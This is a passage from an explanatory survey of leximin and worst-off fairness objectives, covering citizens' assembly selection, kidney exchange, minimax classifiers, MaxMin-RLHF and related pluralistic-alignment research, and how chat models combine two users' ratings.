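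An approximate solver also works. If it always reaches at least 90% of the best weighted sum, leximin ranks the resulting lottery at least as high as it would rank any other lottery after cutting everyone's expected utility to 90%. In participatory budgeting, where voters decide which projects to fund, maximising the weighted sum is a knapsack problem. Efficient algorithms can solve knapsack problems to any desired accuracy, so they can now be used to compute leximin budget lotteries to any desired accuracy too.

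The method requires that nobody's utility be negative, and it is fair only in expectation. If two people want the same indivisible item, each has an even chance of getting it, but one of them still gets nothing.

### When small errors matter

Solvers stop when they are close to the optimum, and leximin is discontinuous, so a tiny error in an early step could in principle change the later ones a lot. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) works out when this happens, allowing every step of the algorithm to miss its optimum by a small tolerance. If the options form a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a cube or a pyramid, the result comes as close to the leximin optimum as desired once the tolerance is small enough. This covers lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, which always form a polytope.

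On curved sets, a small error in one step can cause a large error in a later one. In one example, the options are triples (x, y, z) with x between −1 and 0, y and z between 0 and 1, and y² at most −x(1 − z). The highest possible x is 0, which forces y to be 0 and lets z reach 1, so leximin picks (0, 0, 1). Now suppose the first step returns x = −0.0001. Then y can be as high as 0.01, and the second step might return 0.005. Holding y there limits z to 3/4. The same drop in z can occur however small the error in x is.

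Even on a polytope, a solver's tolerance may need to be very small. On the line segment from (0.001, 0.001, 1) to (0, 2/3, 2/3), leximin picks the first endpoint, but a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 might return the second. That error lowers the highest value by a third, but it also raises the middle value from almost nothing to 2/3, so many people would call it an improvement. Leximin is most sensitive to numerical error in cases like this, where a difference of 0.001 in the lowest value overrides everything else.

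The choice of algorithm also matters. A common version finds the highest value that everyone can reach together, fixes the values of those who can't go higher, then repeats for the rest. Suppose two people share one unit and the solver returns 0.49 each instead of 0.5. Either person could then have 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the algorithm fixes nobody and may never stop. Hartman and colleagues show that the version based on sums always finishes, and they bound its error. Their standard is more forgiving than that of Abernethy and colleagues, because a result fails only if some position could be much higher without lowering any position below it. By that standard (−0.0001, 0.005, 3/4) is acceptable, since raising z would mean lowering x or y.

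One can also minimise a single score, the sum of exp(−cu) over everyone's welfare u, instead of proceeding in steps. With c = 1, this ranks the earlier outcomes A = (2, 5, 5), B = (2, 4, 9) and C = (3, 3, 3) in the order A, C, B. With c = 2, it gives leximin's order, C, A, B. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the minimiser approaches the leximin optimum as c grows, provided small errors are harmless on the set of outcomes. The two lowest positions approach their leximin values quickly, but the others can still fall short for arbitrarily large c.

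### Selecting a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers typically invite thousands of people at random, and 2 to 5% volunteer. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often than others, so organisers set quotas. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example. Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. In the district example, three seats for six volunteers would give each a chance of 1/2, but only volunteers in the middle district can have that chance.

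Leximin avoids some of its usual problems here. Selection probabilities are on the same scale for everyone, so comparing them requires no judgement about who is better off. They always add up to the number of seats, so the utilitarian rule, applied to these probabilities, is indifferent between all lotteries, and raising the lowest probability does not reduce the total.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, introduced an algorithm called LEXIMIN for this task. Earlier algorithms picked panel members one at a time, avoiding people who seemed likely to cause a quota violation later. They usually found a valid panel but didn't control each person's chance of selection. LEXIMIN first computes a lottery over valid panels, then draws a panel from it. It computes the lottery by column generation, which starts with a few valid panels and finds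 the fairest lottery over them. The algorithm then uses an integer program to find the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it, and repeats the process until no further panel would help.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the algorithm that the Sortition Foundation in Britain had previously used, on ten real pools of 70 to 1,727 volunteers. In nine of the ten pools, LEGACY gave some volunteers a near-zero chance of selection. Under LEXIMIN, the lowest chance was 26% to 65% of an equal chance, with a median of 49%. In the largest pool, where 110 people were needed and an equal chance would have been 6.4%, the lowest chance rose from at most 0.03% under LEGACY to 2.6% under LEXIMIN. In the median pool, LEGACY gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone. Running times ranged from one second to 67 minutes.

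The people LEGACY was unlikely to select tended to have several characteristics that were overrepresented among volunteers. Even if such people volunteer more often, that can't make up for the lowest chances of selection. The average chance was typically more than 100 times the lowest one, so people with the lowest chance would have to volunteer more than 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when average response rates are 2 to 5%.

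By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had selected more than 40 panels with LEXIMIN. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned the lottery into a list of 1,000 panels and drew a three-digit number live to choose one. Volunteers could check their own chances by counting how many of the panels they were on.

### Volunteers who lie

Organisers rely on what volunteers say about themselves. If someone from the largest district in the example pretends to live in the smallest, each district appears to have two volunteers, and the liar's chance of selection rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The chance of the honest volunteer in the smallest district falls from 1 to 1/2. Any rule that treats volunteers from the same district alike, not just leximin, would produce the same result.

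With overlapping quotas, however, lying can raise a person's chance of selection far more under leximin. Suppose a panel of two needs one graduate and one non-graduate, and also one person from the city and one from the countryside. The volunteers are eight city graduates, two city non-graduates and three rural graduates. A city graduate could only serve with a rural non-graduate, and there are none, so the eight have no chance. Each rural graduate has a chance of 1/3. If one of them hides their degree, the eight city graduates can serve, but only alongside the liar. Leximin raises their chances by selecting the liar 80% of the time, which gives everyone else a 10% chance. With 98 city graduates instead of eight, the liar's chance would be 98%.

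Flanigan and others proved in 2024 that this can happen in general: as pools grow, a liar can gain almost a full seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that leximin raises low chances without regard for high ones. Minimax, which here means making the highest chance as low as possible, protects best against lying but often leaves many people with no chance at all. They therefore propose Goldilocks, which minimises

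highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance.

The first term penalises chances that are too high, the second those that are too low, and γ sets the balance between them. With γ = 1, the rules give these chances in the example after the lie:

| Rule | The liar | Each of the 8 city graduates | Each of the other 4 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
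| Goldilocks | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Minimax | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Goldilocks halves the city graduates' chances in order to cut the liar's chance nearly in half. Leximin rules out this sort of trade-off, but there is a good reason to make it here, because a very high chance rewards dishonesty.

In most of the real pools that Baharav and Flanigan studied, Goldilocks came close to both maximizing the lowest selection chance and minimizing the highest. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) later compared Goldilocks with leximin on 47 pools, and its results suggest that the practical difference is often small. The lowest chance averaged 8.0% under leximin and 7.7% under Goldilocks, while the highest averaged 97.5% under leximin and 95.8% under Goldilocks. In the median pool, someone was certain to be selected under either rule. No rule can lower a person's chance if every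 valid panel must include them.

Leximin rewards lying in some settings but not in others. Abernethy and colleagues cite a proof that it is truthful in "cake sharing", where a group chooses which part of a resource to share. In that setting people report what they want, so a false report risks getting them something they don't want. A volunteer who lies about having a degree doesn't run this risk, because they still get the seat they wanted.

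### The same chances from different panels

Lotteries that give everyone the same selection probabilities can differ in who serves with whom. In the district example, drawing each of the six panels with probability 1/6 gives everyone their leximin chance of selection. A lottery over only four of those panels gives the same chances. Call the middle district's volunteers M1 and M2 and the largest district's L1, L2 and L3. The second lottery picks M1 and L1 with probability 1/3, M2 and L3 with probability 1/3, M1 and L2 with probability 1/6, and M2 and L2 with probability 1/6. Under this lottery, M1 and L3 never serve together.

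Column generation tends to produce lotteries of the second kind, because it stops as soon as it has enough panels. De Azevedo and Gölz instead maximise entropy, a measure of how random a draw is. If quotas are the only constraint, this means choosing uniformly among all valid panels. The procedure is easy to explain as drawing names at random, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel fails. Doing this literally would take far too long, so their algorithm, MaxEntropy, counts the valid ways to complete a partial panel and uses the counts to guide the draw. It found a panel for 78 of 86 real pools.

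Pure MaxEntropy protects people with low chances of selection much less than leximin does. Across the 47 pools, the median of the lowest chance was 0.8%, compared with 5.2% for leximin. MaxEntropy is provably hard to manipulate in large pools that meet certain conditions, but the guarantee may not cover small pools. In the example with the hidden degree, eight of the twelve valid panels include the liar, so MaxEntropy would select them two-thirds of the time.

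A second algorithm, FairMaxEntropy, takes leximin's selection probabilities as a target and spreads them over as wide a range of panels as possible. This raised leximin's score from 0.82 to 0.91 on a normalised measure of how many different combinations of characteristics a panel contains. The wider range also helps groups that no quota protects. When de Azevedo and Gölz left out one set of quotas, such as age, column generation often produced lotteries in which no panel would have met the omitted quotas. FairMaxEntropy did better, but it is slow, and it handled leximin's probabilities in only 48 of the 86 pools.

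Organisers can run LEXIMIN and Goldilocks on Panelot, a website for selecting panels, or with an open-source tool. The 2026 paper came with open-source code for MaxEntropy and a plan to add it to Panelot, possibly followed by FairMaxEntropy.

### Kidneys and indivisible goods

Many people who need a kidney have a willing donor who is not a match. Exchange programmes let two or three such patient–donor pairs swap donors, and a donor with no particular patient can start a longer chain. The programmes use software to find the best set of exchanges, often the one with the most transplants. Many sets may tie for best, and which patients are included then depends on how the solver happens to break the tie.

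Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, used leximin to choose a lottery over the largest sets of pairs. They tested it on 25 pools built from a US programme's records, each with 200 pairs and 10 donors willing to start a chain. Pairs that the default solver almost always excluded got about a 1-in-5 chance of inclusion, and the number of pairs included stayed the same. Shuffling the order of the solver's input did comparably well, so much of the benefit came from randomisation itself.

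Here leximin only breaks ties that the utilitarian rule leaves open. Giving some patients a chance may require accepting a smaller set, but Chang and colleagues prove that any pair that could take part in a two-way or three-way swap can be included in a set at most three pairs smaller than the largest. In about half of their pools, giving all such pairs a chance meant leaving out at most one extra pair. If a programme allows only two-way swaps and uses only the largest sets, the leximin lottery also minimises the Gini coefficient and maximises the product of everyone's chances, so no one has to decide how much priority the worst off should have.

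Leximin looks worse when used to allocate indivisible goods without a lottery. Lin, Wu and Zhou (2025), in *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair*, consider two people, one of whom values every item at 1 and the other at k. With k = 10 and 110 items, leximin gives the first person 100 items and the second person 10, so each bundle is worth 100 to its owner. The second person values the first person's bundle at 1,000. Even with one item removed, they value it at 990, almost ten times the value of their own, and this ratio grows without limit as k increases.

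Whether this is unfair depends on what the numbers mean. If the second person gets ten times as much welfare from each item, leximin has made the two equally well off. If the second person gets the same enjoyment and only reports it in larger numbers, leximin has penalised them for their choice of scale. Maximising the product of the two people's values gives each of them 55 items whatever k is, because multiplying one person's values by a constant doesn't change which allocation has the largest product.

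## Worst-off objectives in machine learning and language-model alignment

Machine-learning errors and rewards are harder to compare across groups than selection probabilities, which mean the same thing for every volunteer. Developers still have to combine them into one training objective. Most take an average, which lets small gains for a large group outweigh a large loss for a small one. Researchers first used worst-off objectives to prevent this in classifiers and now apply them to language models.

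### Classifiers and reinforcement learning

Minimax group fairness means making the highest error rate of any group as low as possible. Suppose a lender has two classifiers that predict who will repay a loan. The first is wrong about 5% of a large group and 35% of a small one, while the second is wrong about 18% and 20%. If the large group makes up 90% of applicants, the first has the lower average error, 8% against 18.2%. The second is the minimax choice because its highest group error rate is 20% rather than 35%.

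Diana and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find such classifiers through a game between two algorithms. One trains a classifier to minimise a weighted average of the groups' errors, and the other repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the highest error. In the example, the second classifier becomes the better choice once the small group's weight passes about 46%. The method needs only an ordinary training procedure that accepts weights, much as the general method for leximin lotteries needs only a utilitarian solver.

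Many definitions of fairness instead require equal error rates. The lender could meet that requirement by deliberately making the second classifier err more often on the large group, until that group's error rate is 20% too, but this would help nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticised fair machine learning in 2023 for levelling down in this way. Diana and colleagues found real data sets on which minimax was clearly preferable to equalising errors.

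Like maximin, minimax allows levelling down but does not require it. A lexicographic extension, also published in 2021, then minimises the second-highest error, so it prefers a second-highest error of 18% to one of 20%. The extension needed an approximate definition because small inaccuracies matter here, as they do when computing leximin.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If its actions affect several users, each user has a separate total reward, or return. In 2020, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer trained agents to maximise a weighted sum of these returns called generalised Gini welfare. Unlike leximin, it is a single continuous score, so standard methods can improve it in small steps.

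The researchers specified the rewards used to train those agents. In alignment, developers first have to infer each group's rewards from people's choices, as Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Much of the recent work deals with this difficulty.

### Why one reward model favours large groups

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their rewards:

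P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

When groups of raters disagree, a single reward model fits the average of their choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on how far the resulting language model falls short of the best one for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

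*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same averaging as a voting rule. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to a random alternative. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one group gives answers X, Y and Z rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. If the groups are the same size, all three answers have the same Borda score, so the pooled data cannot show that Y is the compromise. If the first group has 60% of the raters and everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and X wins. Maximin selects Y in both cases.

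Borda scores often favour broadly acceptable answers, so a single reward model need not always give the majority its favourite. But a small group can still do very badly. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance.

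A pooled reward model can lead to poor collective choices even when every party counts equally. Zhong and colleagues found this in a simulation of 24 parties in three clusters with conflicting preferences, where one set of rewards could not represent all three clusters.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, fits a separate reward model to each group. It does not need to know in advance who belongs to which group, but developers have to choose the number of groups. The procedure is as follows:

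1. Assign each rater to the cluster whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Refit each cluster's reward model to its raters' choices, then return to step 1 until the assignments settle.
3. Estimate the average reward that the language model's answers earn from each cluster, and find the cluster with the lowest.
4. Update the language model to raise that cluster's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, then return to step 3.

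Steps 1 and 2 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for finding hidden groups in data. They require several choices from each rater. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison per rater, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell these populations apart, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences.

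The last two steps implement maximin rather than leximin, so they give no priority to the second worst-off cluster. Each cluster's reward is an average over many prompts, so good answers on one topic can offset bad answers on another.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to write film reviews. One group, with 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the other wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced ones that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because neither group cared much about what the other wanted.

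The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. With 60 raters split evenly between two groups, the clustering was correct after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged answers to 50 prompts according to each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original, for the group it served worse.

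| Training method | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 52.0 | 53.7 | 52.6 |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 45.0 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, since the clustering also started from equal groups. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over that row ranges from less than one percentage point to 5.5, and with 50 prompts, one prompt accounts for about two points. MaxMin-RLHF also did better for both groups in every pair. The experiment therefore suggests that separate reward models are useful, but it doesn't show how much a better-off group would have to give up in a real conflict.

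Zhong and colleagues study a simpler setting, in which group membership is known and rewards depend on a small number of features shared by all groups. Their method estimates a range of plausible rewards for each group, then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable rewards in those ranges. They prove that the gap between the worst-off group's welfare and the highest achievable minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per group. The same rate holds for maximising the groups' average welfare or the product of their welfare levels.

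They do not analyse leximin. They prove approximate Pareto efficiency for the product but not for the minimum. They also assume that raters are honest and cite later work showing that people can benefit from misreporting their preferences under rules like these.

### Learned rewards have no common scale

To find the worst-off group, MaxMin-RLHF has to compare one group's reward with another's. The Bradley–Terry model gives no basis for this, because it uses only differences between rewards. If we add 1 to all of a group's rewards, the model predicts the same choices.

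Zhong and colleagues note that such a constant cancels out of every comparison but can change which language model is best. Their constant is the same for every group, so it affects the product of the groups' welfare levels but not which option has the highest minimum welfare. When each group has its own reward model, each has its own arbitrary constant, and these constants can change the maximin choice. This last point is an inference from theirs, but it follows directly from the formula.

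Reward gaps are also hard to compare between groups. A group that chooses its preferred answer 88% of the time gets a reward gap twice as large as one that does so 73% of the time. The first group may care more, or its members may be more careful or more alike.

The example with answers X, Y and Z shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the first group's fitted rewards are still 1, 0.5 and 0, but the second group chooses more consistently, so its rewards are 0, 2 and 4. Each row of the table below fits the groups' choices equally well if any rescaling is undone before predicting them.

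| Adjustment | First group (X, Y, Z) | Second group (X, Y, Z) | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set each group's lowest reward to 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 2, 4 | Y |
| Then add 1 to the second group's rewards | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 3, 5 | X |
| Set each group's mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | Y |
| Measure each group against its own ideal model | 0.42, −0.08, −0.58 | −3.04, −1.04, 0.96 | Z |

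Apart from the second row, these are all normalisations that researchers have used. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, explain that they are especially important for maximin, because if one group's reward is always the lowest, training will largely ignore the others. They use the last one, which replaces r with

r − β log E[exp(r/β)],

where E is the average over the original model's answers and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. (The table uses β = 1 and assumes that the original model gives the three answers equally often.) The subtracted term equals the best score, after the penalty, that a model trained for that group alone could achieve. Maximin then amounts to keeping the shared model as close as possible to the ideal model of whichever group it is furthest from.

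All three normalisations remove the arbitrary constant, but they define being badly off differently. Setting the lowest reward to 0 measures how far a group is above its worst answer, while Wang and colleagues' method measures how far it is below its ideal. The second group has large reward gaps, so it looks much worse off under Wang and colleagues' method. We can't determine from people's choices which standard is right, so those choices don't provide the level comparability that leximin needs.

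One way around this is to measure something that already has a common scale. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide a limited budget for human feedback when AI predictions fill in the remaining labels. They score each person from 0 to 1 by how accurately the labels represent their preferences, then maximise a sum that gives extra weight to people with low scores. With enough extra weight, the result is the maximin allocation. In tests with simulated people, they prioritised a designated group and people with low scores. Collecting true labels for 20% of comparisons then closed 75 to 86% of the gap in average prediction quality between training on AI labels alone and on true labels alone. However, a model can predict someone's preferences accurately and still give them answers they dislike.

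### Who counts as a group

Even with a common scale, maximin protects groups, not the individuals in them. Suppose 90 members of a cluster have a welfare of 5 and the other ten have 1, while everyone in a second cluster has 4. The first cluster averages 4.6, so maximin will help the second, although the ten worst-off people are in the first. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn of a similar problem with opinion surveys. If two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an answer, a model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall average.

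Using more clusters might reveal the ten people, but the right number may be unclear from the data. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups that preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. They tried two to six clusters and chose three based on how well separated the clusters were. The separation score was only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect, and the clusters only partly matched the true groups. Separate reward models still raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 40% to 64%. Imperfect clusters can therefore help predict preferences, but they are a weak basis for deciding who is worst off.

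Estimates are also noisier for smaller groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove an error bound whose main term is ten times as large for a group with 1% of the population as for the population as a whole. Noise is a particular problem for maximin because maximin acts on the lowest estimate. If several groups are equally well off, it will prioritize whichever has the lowest estimate by chance, which is more likely to be a small group. Zhong and colleagues' cautious method can strengthen this effect, because fewer comparisons widen the range of plausible rewards and lower its bottom end. A group may therefore look worst off just because few of its members gave feedback, and maximin would put no limit on what others must give up for it.

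### Comparing ways to combine preferences

Training to raise the minimum doesn't always produce the highest minimum. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous, treating the three objectives as groups. They compared MaxMin-RLHF, an equal mixture of three models each trained for one objective, and their own method, which finds the maximin mixture without further reinforcement learning. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the lowest of the three win rates was 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF, 44.8% for the equal mixture and 46.3% for their method. All three methods did worse than the original model on their weakest objective. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1%, 50.0% and 53.1%.

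Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, used survey data from many countries to test four rules for combining the countries' rewards. In their federated set-up, each country's data stayed private and only its rewards went to a central server. The server trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on the minimum, average or maximum reward, or on an adaptive combination that gave more weight to countries the model had served badly so far. In one task, the model ranked survey answers by popularity, and its score depended on how many it put in the right position.

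| Rule used in training | Average score across countries | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Training on the minimum gave the lowest score in both columns, though the worst country's scores differ very little. It may have scored lowest because the server took the minimum separately for each question, so a different country could determine the reward each time. MaxMin-RLHF instead averages over prompts before identifying the worst-off group. Adaptive weighting did well on average, but in this task it did not protect the worst-served country better than plain averaging. (The study's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but the results table lists it as the average.)

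Brodkey and colleagues avoid some of the conflict by letting the model give different answers to different groups. They measure each group's distortion, which is the welfare it would get from its own best fixed mix of answers, divided by the welfare it actually gets. A value of 1 means the group does as well as it would with that mix, and higher values are worse. Distortion compares each group's welfare with what is possible for that group, though the ratio still depends on where zero is set. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses equally consistently.

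They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learned one mix of coffees for everyone. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the single learned mix was worse for the worst-served group than random choice. In a second test, with AI-generated ratings of answers to a question, random choice did worst, at 1.74, compared with 1.07 for their method and 1.36 for the single mix.

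### What deployed models do

The training experiments described here used models with at most seven billion parameters, and none of these studies reports a deployed product trained on a worst-off objective. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments instead reduce raters' judgments to a majority vote before fitting the reward model, which discards the minority's choices before any later step could protect them.

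Deployed models sometimes have to combine people's preferences to answer a request, such as when two friends ask for help choosing a restaurant. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two users' ratings of five options. In one case, the users rated one option 1 and 9, which gave it the higher sum, and another 4 and 4, which gave it the higher minimum. When the users let the model decide how to combine their ratings, GPT and Qwen chose the first option and Claude chose the second.

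Du tested the models on 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed, half with synthetic ratings and half with real film ratings. The table shows how often each model recommended the option with the highest minimum rating when the users did not say how to combine their ratings.

| Model | Synthetic ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.2% | 73.1% |
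| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 40.8% | 39.1% |

These figures describe the models' behaviour and do not show how the companies trained them. The models did not follow a stable rule either, since repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8 to 20% of cases. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use. When users said they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost always explained which option each rule would favour and asked the users to choose.
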